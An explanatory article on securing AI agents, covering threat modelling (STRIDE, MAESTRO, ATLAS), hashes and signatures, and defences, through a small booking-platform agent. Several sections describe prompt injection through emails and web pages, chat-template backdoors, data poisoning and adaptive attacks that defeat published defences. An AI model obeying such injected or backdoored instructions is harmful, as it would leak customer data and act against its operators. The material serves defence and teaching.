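# Threat modelling, audit trails and model integrity for AI systems

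## The parts of an AI system and the basic ideas of security

Threat modelling, audit trails and model integrity are all part of securing an AI system. A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who or what could harm it and how, and what its operators will do about those threats. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an authorised person reconstruct what the system did and under whose authority. Model integrity means that a team is running the model it meant to run and that nobody has tampered with it.

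These ideas come from ordinary computer security, which usually protects a program or a database. Language models complicate them because a model can follow instructions in almost any text it receives, and because its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

### One request through a booking agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a solo developer who runs a small online booking platform with help from an AI agent. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps. The developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on their workstation, and mostly instructs it over Telegram, a messaging app. An email plugin lets it read and answer customer support mail on the developer's behalf. The company is invented, but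 the set-up is based on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings.

The agent can run shell commands, browse the web, read and change files, send messages, and search a long-term memory. Its workspace holds the product's source code and a file with the database password and the keys to outside services. One PostgreSQL database holds the customer records, bookings and invoices, and the public website, the payment software and the reporting dashboard all depend on it. By default, the agent runs without a sandbox, a sealed environment that would limit what its commands can touch, and it acts without asking the developer to confirm. The language model is Anthropic's Claude, which runs on remote servers. The agent connects to it with an API key, a kind of password for software.

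Suppose a customer emails to say that she cannot make Friday and wants to cancel. The email goes to the gateway, the program that carries everything between the messaging channels, the model and the tools. The gateway gathers the email, any relevant notes from memory, the recent conversation and the system prompt for the model. The system prompt holds the application designer's standing instructions. At this point these are separate items, each labelled with its role.

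A language model cannot use them in that form, because it only continues a sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text. So a chat template, a small script shipped with the model, joins the labelled items into one sequence and adds control tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models, notes that the result is still just a sequence of tokens and that two models built from the same base may need different formats. Developers don't see this formatting when they use a hosted model like Claude, but anyone who runs a downloaded model has the template on their own disk.

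This small step matters for security because it puts the designer's standing instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text. The control tokens mark which is which, but nothing forces the model to treat the email only as information.

The model then continues the text with a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a command that marks one booking as cancelled. The tool software, not the model, runs the command, which changes the database, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read. The model then writes a second tool call, which sends the customer a confirmation. It may also save a note to memory, which can affect how the agent handles a different request weeks later.

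An asset is anything that needs protection. Van hamme and colleagues count seven in this arrangement: the API credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the agent application, the database, and the platform's end users. The users need protection because the agent writes to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controlled the agent could ask them for their passwords over a channel they already trust.

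### Where the model came from

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats an AI system as the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the software around it. Making a language model starts with collecting a very large body of text. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that text, and the training process stores them in the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on material chosen for a particular task, such as answering questions in a conversation.

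Google (2023) compares a training run to a software build, the step that turns source code into a working program, and training data to a dependency, the outside material that a build draws in. An attacker can tamper with training much as they can tamper with a build or a dependency. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read a whole pre-training corpus the way an engineer can read a suspicious software library.

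After training, the developers package the weights with configuration files, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and usually the chat template. Some packages also include loading code or a computational graph, which describes the calculations the model performs. Any file needed to run the model is a model artifact. The publisher uploads the package to a public hub, a user downloads it (sometimes from a third party who has repackaged it), and loading software reads the weights into memory.

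A person who downloads a model downloads programs as well as numbers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) makes this point about the chat template, which runs every time someone calls the model.

The booking developer does none of this work, because Anthropic trains, stores and serves Claude. The developer has to trust that the model behind the API is the one advertised. If the developer switched to an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, the developer would be responsible for the packaging, download and loading.

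### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms to information by whether they affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), another NIST publication, defines confidentiality as preserving the authorised limits on who may see or disclose information. Integrity means guarding against improper change or destruction, and it includes being able to show that information is authentic and that its author cannot later disown it. Availability means timely and reliable access. The *MATRA* case study has a good example of each.

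To breach confidentiality, a malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment that contains hidden instructions, perhaps in invisible characters. The agent reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records as instructed, and sends them out. The customer needs no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message, and can already reach the agent legitimately because its job is to answer support email.

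The integrity example involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so the command cancels every booking older than 90 days, including the paid ones. Customers get false cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

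An attacker can harm availability by planting an instruction on a web page that the agent visits. The instruction tells the agent to run a query that pairs every booking in the database with every other. The number of rows in the result grows with the square of the number of bookings, not exponentially as Van hamme and colleagues say, so 100,000 bookings would give ten billion rows. The query uses up the database's capacity, and the booking site goes down for everyone.

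People use "integrity" in several senses. Cawthra and colleagues also give a narrower definition of data integrity, under which nobody has altered the data in an unauthorised manner. The agent that cancelled the paid bookings had full permission to write to the database, so, read literally, this definition does not cover what it did. But Cawthra and colleagues list honest mistakes among the causes of integrity problems, and the broader wording about improper modification clearly covers the case. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about attacks on machine learning, use "integrity violation" for a system forced to misperform in line with an attacker's objective, which excludes the accident. Model integrity is a separate matter, because the model that botched the cancellation may have been exactly the one the developer chose, unaltered.

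### Vulnerability, threat and risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) distinguishes between these words, which are almost interchangeable in everyday speech. *MATRA* builds on the guide.

A vulnerability is a weakness that something could exploit, such as the agent's unlimited permission to write to the live database. A threat is a circumstance or event that could cause harm through the system, such as an email arriving with hidden instructions. A threat source is a person, organisation, accident or AI agent from which the harm could come. Several sources can lead to the same event. For example, a spiteful customer, a competitor or a model error could each cause a mass cancellation of bookings. Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how much damage it would do.

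The developer can remove the weakness but not the threats. No setting on the workstation will stop customers from being malicious or make the model infallible, but the developer can give the agent a read-only database account. This lowers the risk of corrupted bookings from 6 to 3 on the nine-point scale that Van hamme and colleagues use, though the agent can then no longer cancel bookings for customers.

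A threat also poses no risk to an organisation that has no weakness for it to exploit. NIST gives the example of an organisation that runs no database and so faces no risk from attacks on databases. The guide also warns that risk assessments are often imprecise, and that any assessment goes out of date as the system and its surroundings change.

### Prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors

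Much of what is specific to AI security involves one of three threats, each affecting a different point between the training data and the finished reply.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because an application joins untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted. The injection is direct when the attacker enters the text as a user of the system, and indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

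Data poisoning is adding or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker needs to control only part of the data and can poison it long before anyone deploys the model.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the behaviour would appear often enough to make people suspicious.

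Data poisoning is a method of attack and a backdoor is a possible result, and each can occur without the other. People often confuse them because poisoned data is a standard way to plant a backdoor. But poisoned data may simply make a model worse at its job, with no trigger involved, and a backdoor need not come from training. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes an attack in which the attacker takes a legitimate model, edits only the chat template, and uploads the package again with the weights unchanged. When a trigger phrase appears in the input, the edited template adds hidden instructions to the text the model reads. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places the attacker's instructions in the system prompt, where the model gives them high priority.

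If the booking developer had downloaded such a model, a filter that checks incoming emails for suspicious instructions would not have helped, because the instructions would have come from the template. The email might have contained only a harmless-looking phrase. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the altered packages also passed every automated security scan on the largest public hub for open models. Whether "the model" has been tampered with therefore depends on whether the term includes the template as well as the weights, and a check on the weights alone would find nothing wrong.

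### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash, or digest, is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. A hash function computes a digest of, for example, 256 bits from a file of any size, whether a one-line email or many gigabytes of weights. The NIST standard calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find data that matches a given digest, or two different pieces of data with the same digest. Some files must share a digest because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody should be able to find such a pair in practice.

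If the developer records the digest of a model file today and computes it again next month, a match shows that the file has not changed in between. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012) gives this use for digests. Engineers can extend the same check to a long log by combining many digests in a structure called a Merkle tree. However, a matching digest does not show who made the file, because anyone can compute a digest of anything. If an attacker replaces both the model on a download page and the digest printed beside it, the two will still match.

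A digital signature closes that gap by using a secret, the signer's private key, which is paired with a public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer typically computes a digest of the data and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then recompute the digest and check the signature against it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed.

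Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret. Anyone who steals it can sign whatever they like, and every check will succeed. The person checking also needs to know whose public key they are using. An attacker can edit a chat template and sign the new package with their own key. The signature will be valid, so it will fool anyone who doesn't check whose key was used.

A signature also doesn't show whether the content is safe. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, the signature is genuine but the model is still poisoned. When Google (2025) announced a model-signing library made with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, it rightly claimed only that users can verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. Google's earlier article slightly overstated the protection when it said that code signing "prevents tampering after publication".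 Signing lets people detect tampering, provided that somebody runs the check before loading the file.

### Three questions

The booking developer might open the dashboard and find paid bookings marked as cancelled. The cause could be a hostile email, a badly written database command, or a trigger phrase in a model that somebody altered before the developer downloaded it. The developer cannot tell which from the cancelled bookings alone.

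The developer should have worked out what could go wrong before connecting the agent to the database, and a threat model is the organised way to do this. Finding out what happened afterwards depends on whether the audit trail kept the email, the command and the instruction behind it. Every time the agent starts, the system needs to confirm that it is running the right model, using hashes, signatures and checks on the machine that runs the model.

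## What a threat model is and how a team builds one

A threat model is specific to one system, such as the booking agent. Threat modelling is the work of producing one. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Associates, defines it as a family of structured, repeatable processes for making rational decisions about security. The firm's founder, Adam Shostack, worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and has written two books on it.

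People confuse threat models with several other documents and exercises. One is a list of known attacks on other systems. The developer can learn from such a list that attackers hide instructions in emails, but not that this agent reads support mail and can write to the live database.

In a penetration test, specialists attack a working system and report how far they got. The results cover only the routes the specialists tried, and usually arrive after the team has made the expensive design decisions. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* recommends starting from the architecture, so that a team can concentrate on its most important systems rather than respond to "random" findings from tests. Threat modelling and penetration testing overlap, since a tester needs at least an informal idea of what could go wrong before attacking anything.

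A risk register lists an organisation's risks, usually with an owner, a rating and a decision for each. Shostack + Associates divide the work roughly by job, with engineers and security staff identifying the attacks and risk managers or lawyers deciding on the trade-offs. In a one-person company, the same person does both, and the threat model supplies the entries for the register.

A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of test cases, such as how often it obeys instructions hidden in emails. A rate of one email in a hundred might be tolerable for an assistant that only drafts replies for a human to check, but one successful attack on the booking agent could expose every customer's records. The evaluation gives the same figure for both systems, so the team still needs a threat model to work out how much harm that failure rate could cause in its own system.

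### Shostack's four questions

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions. The team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" It then decides how to respond to each problem and, at the end, asks whether it did a good job. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) traces the wording of these questions to work between 2006 and 2014.

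The wording of the question matters. Shostack objects to "What are we building?", for example, because it leads a team to re-analyse everything it has already built, although changes are easiest to make in the part it is working on now.

For an AI system, the first answer should include who runs the model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes training a model, operating one that somebody else trained, and calling one through an API. The booking developer calls Claude, so they have to think about what customer information leaves the workstation in each call.

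Teams usually draw a data flow diagram that shows the outside parties, the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and how it moves between them. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for software developers, also asks for a written description of the use case and a note of every place where one part of the system trusts another.

On the booking agent's diagram, the outside parties are the customers, the developer, Anthropic's servers and any website the agent visits. The gateway, the tool software and the payment software are processes. The memory, the workspace files and the database are stores. A customer's email flows to the gateway, the gateway sends a prompt to Claude, Claude returns a tool call, and the tool software sends a command to the database.

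The team then draws the trust boundaries, the lines that data or commands cross when they pass between parts it trusts to different degrees. One runs between the customer and the gateway, because a stranger's text enters there. Another runs between the workstation and Anthropic, and a third between the tool software and the database. People forget to draw these lines. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) recalls a student who thought a diagram drawn by a language model was "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

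The most important trust boundary for this agent is between Claude's reply and the tool software. Claude has just read a stranger's email, so its tool call may do what the stranger wants. If the diagram treats Claude as an ordinary trusted service, the arrow for that call crosses no boundary and nobody examines it.

Once the diagram is drawn, the team asks what can go wrong at each boundary. Shostack prefers this question to "What are the threats?" because people who don't know the jargon can answer it, and because it avoids arguments over what counts as a threat. The accidental cancellation of paid bookings is a valid answer, even though it involves no attack.

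The answer to the third question can be to reduce the risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. The developer could reduce the risk of corrupted bookings with the read-only database account that Van hamme and colleagues tested on their scale. Moving the file of passwords and keys to a machine the agent cannot reach would eliminate one route to them. Insurance could transfer some of the cost of a breach. The developer might also accept that the agent will sometimes send a clumsy reply. Shostack counts choosing a response as threat modelling but making the repair as ordinary engineering, because combining the two makes threat modelling look slower and more laborious than it is.

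To answer the last question, the team checks that the diagram matches the actual system, that every threat has a recorded decision, and that a test would catch the problem if it came back. For example, the developer could test the agent by emailing it a harmless hidden instruction and seeing whether it obeys. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, which Shostack wrote with colleagues, asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. He thinks this helps beginners but draws attention away from longer-term signs such as less rework and fewer serious findings.

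### The six STRIDE categories

The question "What can go wrong?" is hard to answer without prompts. STRIDE, a mnemonic that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in the 1990s, helps teams answer it. Each letter stands for a type of threat, and each type violates a property the system should have.

| Category | Property at stake | Element of the booking agent | What could go wrong |
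|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else | Authenticity | Telegram account | A thief takes over the developer's account and gives the agent orders |
| Tampering: changing something without authority | Integrity | Long-term memory | Someone plants a false note about refunds, and the agent acts on it weeks later |
| Repudiation: claiming not to have done something | Non-repudiation | Database log | The developer and the agent share one account, so nobody can show which of them cancelled a booking |
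| Information disclosure: giving information to someone who shouldn't have it | Confidentiality | Workspace files | The agent sends the database password to a stranger |
| Denial of service: using up resources that a service needs | Availability | Database | A query that pairs every booking with every other takes the site down |
| Elevation of privilege: letting someone do what they have no authority to do | Authorisation | Tool software | A customer who may only ask about their own booking causes the agent to run a shell command |

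Repudiation is the least intuitive of the six categories. Shostack + Associates point out that it need not involve a lie, since the developer may not remember cancelling the booking. In a full exercise, the team tries all six categories on every element and on every arrow that crosses a boundary, though many combinations yield no threats.

### Whether STRIDE is enough for AI agents

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls STRIDE a good starting point but says that it lacks the scope to cover data poisoning and does not handle the autonomous behaviour of agents well. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance (which cuts across the others), and the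 wider ecosystem in which agents deal with users and businesses. The team works through a list of threats for each layer.

The complaint about data poisoning seems weak to me as a complaint about the categories.

 

Poisoning is an unauthorised change to data, so Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* classifies it as tampering. Teams are more likely to miss it because they apply STRIDE to a diagram that omits the training data. The booking developer's diagram stops at Anthropic's API. Adding a box for the training data behind the API would show the threat, although the developer could do little about it beyond choosing a different model.

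Huang's argument is stronger for autonomous behaviour. The accidental cancellation of paid bookings fits none of the six STRIDE categories well. It counts as tampering only if "unauthorised" means "not what the developer asked for", which stretches the category. Shostack, probably the best-known advocate of STRIDE, keeps it for the whole system but also adds PHANTOM-B, a list of eight prompts, for the parts that involve a language model. The prompts include hallucination and over-reliance on the model. He maintains, though, that ordinary data flow diagrams need no extension.

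*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, attributes the problem instead to AI breaking the assumption that each component has a fixed role. An agent is a process, but it also stores and carries data and acts on its own, and it may be a trusted insider for one task and a hostile outsider for another. On this view, STRIDE still works if the team applies its questions to the agent in each of those roles. The article is inconsistent, though, because it also claims that STRIDE "breaks down for agentic AI" for the same reason.

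Bishop Fox compares STRIDE and MAESTRO using two different versions of an agent that books flights. It applies STRIDE to a simple version that only looks up internal records, and MAESTRO to a version with outside vendors and an approval process. The MAESTRO analysis finds more threats, but any method would find more in the second version because it has more to attack.

It is fairer to test both on the same injected email. The attachment to the support message contains instructions for the booking agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. Sophos classes prompt injection as both spoofing and tampering, because the text is disguised as a legitimate instruction and changes what the system does. The customer also gains the agent's access to the database, which is elevation of privilege, and the records leave the company, which is information disclosure. A different instruction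 in the same attachment could cause a denial of service. If the log shows only that the agent ran the query, the customer can deny any part in it, which is repudiation. The email can therefore fall under all six categories, depending on the instructions it contains.

A team could work through STRIDE and still miss the attack. At the arrow from the customer to the gateway, they would find that the customer is who they claim to be and that nobody altered the email on the way. To see the danger, they would have to ask what the model might do after reading the email, and STRIDE won't prompt that question unless the team already knows that models can follow instructions in the material they read. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes an automated scanner with the same limitation. The scanner correctly flagged code that ran shell commands,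 but missed that a language model chose the commands after reading untrusted input.

The layered view gives the team more places to look. Under data operations, the team would ask whether the email could leave a note in the agent's memory that would affect later requests. Under infrastructure, it would notice that the agent runs without a sandbox and can reach the file of keys. Under observability, it would ask whether anyone would see the records leaving. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats prompt injection as only the first of seven steps. Later steps include reconnaissance, persistence and movement into neighbouring systems.

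But the layers do not show the path the email takes, and they are not always easy to tell apart. Bishop Fox puts an agent's excessive permissions in the security and compliance layer in one passage and in the infrastructure layer in another. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine uses MAESTRO for Shostack's first question, to break a system into parts, and it seems most useful there. The booking developer could draw the data flows, use the layers to check for missing parts, and then apply STRIDE to the result, with the model's output on the untrusted side of a boundary.

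### What MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists supply

Teams can also draw on catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how). MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, from September 2025. That version also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. The grade "feasible", for example, means that somebody has shown the technique to work in research, but it does not mean that criminals have used it.

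The catalogue has since grown. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one industry project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that releases are now monthly. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes release 2026.05, which has 16 tactics and was last modified on 27 May 2026. Because the catalogue changes this often, a team needs to record in its threat model which release it consulted.

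OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes shorter lists for developers. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for language model applications, released in November 2024, starts with prompt injection and includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires. Some of its entries overlap. For example, Shostack notes that "sensitive information disclosure" and "system prompt leakage" are both cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. OWASP added a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025.

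Comparisons between catalogues need some care, because whoever makes the comparison often has a catalogue of their own. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists on seven dimensions. It finds gaps in all of them but gives Cisco's own framework a "yes" on every dimension. It also marks ATLAS as having no coverage of multiple agents and tools, although ATLAS's September 2025 release had already added techniques aimed at agents.

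Even a complete catalogue would be only an input to a threat model. The developer would still have to work out which techniques apply to the booking agent, how much damage each would do there, and which control to choose. ATLAS also describes what adversaries do, so the accidental cancellation of paid bookings has no obvious place in it.

One label can also cover problems that need different defences. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, compares an email tool that leaked messages through blind copies with hostile project files that made a coding assistant run an attacker's code. Both fall under LLM07, "insecure plugin design", in OWASP's 2023 list. Chu recommends verifying the tool before loading it in the first case, and limiting what the assistant can do with the files it reads in the second. In the 2025 list, LLM07 is system prompt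 leakage, so a threat model that cites the number without the year is ambiguous.

### Whether a control at one layer can stop an attack at another

Chu proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model, which has seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning (the "cognitive" layer), memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. He also states a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. If this held for ordinary attacks, the booking developer would need a separate detector at every layer.

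The proof is short. Let *X*₁ to *X*₇ stand for what a control could observe at each layer. The theorem assumes that the layers share no content, and that a "pure" defence at layer *i* bases its alert only on *Xᵢ*. It also assumes that a localised attack at layer *j* leaves the distribution of every other *X* unchanged. The defence therefore receives statistically identical input with and without the attack, and

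P(alert | attack) = P(alert | no attack).

This argument is valid, but it relies almost entirely on the last assumption, which amounts to saying that a detector cannot detect something that doesn't affect its input. Its practical importance depends on how many real attacks have no effect outside their own layer.

The injected email does not work that way. Chu assigns indirect prompt injection to the tool layer. Suppose the developer adds a check at the cognitive layer that reads only the agent's plan and flags any plan to send one customer's records to another. The check can catch the attack without reading the attachment, because the attachment changed the plan.

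The email is a counterexample to the theorem as Chu states it in the main text, which requires only that the attack introduce its payload at a single layer. The appendix adds the requirement that nothing changes at any other layer. The email does not meet that condition, so this version of the theorem does not apply to it. Chu acknowledges in the appendix that the result does not cover effects that the agent itself carries from one layer to another, but most prompt injection causes harm that way.

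The main text also claims that such a defence cannot *block* an attack from another layer, but the read-only database account is a counterexample. If a backdoor in the model's weights makes the agent try to cancel bookings when it sees a trigger phrase, the payload is in the foundation layer and the account restriction is in the tool layer. The database rejects the command even if nobody has detected the backdoor.

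The theorem does apply to some attacks. If a malicious software package copies the keys from the workstation's disk, a filter that reads only incoming emails will receive no sign of the attack. For each control, the developer can ask what information it receives and whether a given attack would change that information.

The second dimension of Chu's scheme, the delay between planting an attack and the harm, holds up better. A false note in the agent's memory may do nothing until another conversation weeks later, so neither conversation's record shows the whole attack. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and delay. Only 9 of 144 classifications concerned the slowest attacks in the top three layers, and no benchmark in the survey tested attacks that cross from one session to another. He did the sorting alone, and his search largely excluded industry advisories and conference talks, so the counts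 are a better guide to published research than to what defenders know.

### Official guidance that asks for threat modelling

Under the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, developers and system operators should analyse the threats to their systems, and their threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, later in 2025, and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

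In the United States, NIST includes threat modelling in its Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, as Shostack + Associates note. A companion document from July 2024, SP 800-218A, extends the framework to generative AI and adds threats such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. NIST also drafted a guide to threat modelling, SP 800-154, in March 2016, with four steps: describe the system and its data, select the routes of attack to consider, describe the controls against them, and analyse the result. According to Shostack + Associates, NIST never formally published it.

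## Who or what can cause harm: attackers, accidents and the AI agent itself

A threat source is anything that could cause harm. NIST's guide to risk assessment includes people, equipment failures and natural events such as floods. Teams name the sources because the same damage can need different defences depending on the source. A filter on incoming email might stop a hostile customer from deleting paid bookings, but it would not stop the developer's own agent from deleting them with a badly written command.

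### Customers, suppliers and insiders

Attackers vary in capability, access and intent. Capability is the skill, time, money and computing power an attacker can use. Access is what they can see and change. Intent is what they want and how far they will go to get it.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes those who can read the weights and follow the calculations inside the model, those who can only send it text but see the probability it gives to each possible next token, and those who see only its finished output. The booking platform's customers have less access than any of these. They can send an email and wait for a reply, and they may never learn what the agent did in between.

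The agent can run shell commands and write to the database, so a customer who takes control of it can do both. Taking control mostly requires persuasive writing. The customer might want a refund they aren't owed, other people's data or revenge for a bad stay, and the developer can't screen for these motives because the platform serves strangers.

A supplier can do harm before any customer writes in. Someone who maintains a plugin, a software package or a repackaged model can change what runs on the workstation and on every other machine that installs it. A thief who steals an honest maintainer's account gets the same access.

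The attack also does not need malicious code. Ox Security, a security vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Some were "skills", packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code on installation. These percentages cover only flagged skills, so they show how hostile skills work but not how common they are.

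An insider with access to training has the deepest access. For the booking agent, this would be someone at Anthropic who could slip poisoned examples into the training data or alter the weights, which would affect everyone who uses the model. The insider would need expertise and would have to get past colleagues and internal checks. The booking agent's developer cannot vet that person or inspect the weights.

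The read-only database account would still limit what the agent could do, but it would not stop a malicious plugin that runs its own code and finds the main database password in the workspace.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Web developers faced a similar problem with databases. A visitor could type a fragment of database code into a form, and a poorly written website would paste it into a command and run it. The standard fix is to send the database a command with a placeholder and send the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it uses the text, so nothing the visitor types can change what the command does.

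Language models have no equivalent, because the same weights process the developer's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens. The model treats the two differently only because it has learned to from examples, and a well-chosen piece of text can overcome this tendency.

Training the model to ignore every instruction in an email would not work either, because a support agent has to follow some instructions from strangers, such as "Please cancel my Friday booking". It has to work out which requests this customer is entitled to make, and attackers can disguise illegitimate ones. One attack that got past a detector in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like an office memo describing a company policy that anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to delete a certain tracking file. A reader who did not know the company's real policies would see nothing suspicious in the wording.

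### How well the defences hold up

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But researchers usually test defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

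Nasr and colleagues instead tailored their attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. Their programs repeatedly generate candidate texts, score them, and use the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful candidates. In another, reinforcement learning trains a model to write better attacks. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

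| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
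| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests largely followed each original paper's own set-up. The tests also assumed a stronger attacker than most of the booking platform's customers. For example, the program attacking the detectors saw a confidence score after each attempt, which no customer would see. The human competition is closer to the developer's situation, because participants had limited information and feedback. Even so, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, whereas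 the automated search succeeded in 69%.

More recent research suggests that training a model on known attacks can disappoint when many of them are rewordings of the same few tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools and retrained one copy on each tool's successful attacks. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks did worse than the copy trained on 4,282, with new attacks hijacking up to 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept repeating themselves. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

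The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks worked on them before the training.

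The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. PromptGuard blocked a little more under one attack, but it discards any document it flags, and the agent using it finished only 16.19% of the user's real tasks.

These results are encouraging, but the models were small and 250 tries is a modest effort. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their designers' own tests. The booking developer should assume that a hostile email will eventually get through.

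### Limiting what an injected agent can do

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes the same assumption. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

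An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person, or some other reliable check, has to approve what it does.

The rule stops an attack by blocking one of the steps it depends on. For example, an attacker can steal customer records through the agent only if the attacker can get an instruction to it and the agent can both read the records and send them somewhere.

The booking agent has all three properties, and by default it acts without anyone's approval. It has to accept email from strangers, because they are its customers, and it needs the booking records to do its job, so the developer has to restrict what it can change or send. The agent could look up a booking and draft the cancellation for the developer to approve. Reviewing every message takes time, however, and Meta warns that users may confirm such requests blindly. Meta's claim that the rule "deterministically"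 reduces the severity of risks is therefore too strong for any set-up that depends on a person's approval.

Meta treats a session as new when the model starts without the earlier text in its context window. But the notes in the agent's long-term memory carry over, so a session that handles no email may still contain a stranger's words. The developer would have to count the memory as untrustworthy input as well.

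Another approach is to settle the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that does this with two models. One receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from the untrusted material but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and applies security rules before each tool call.

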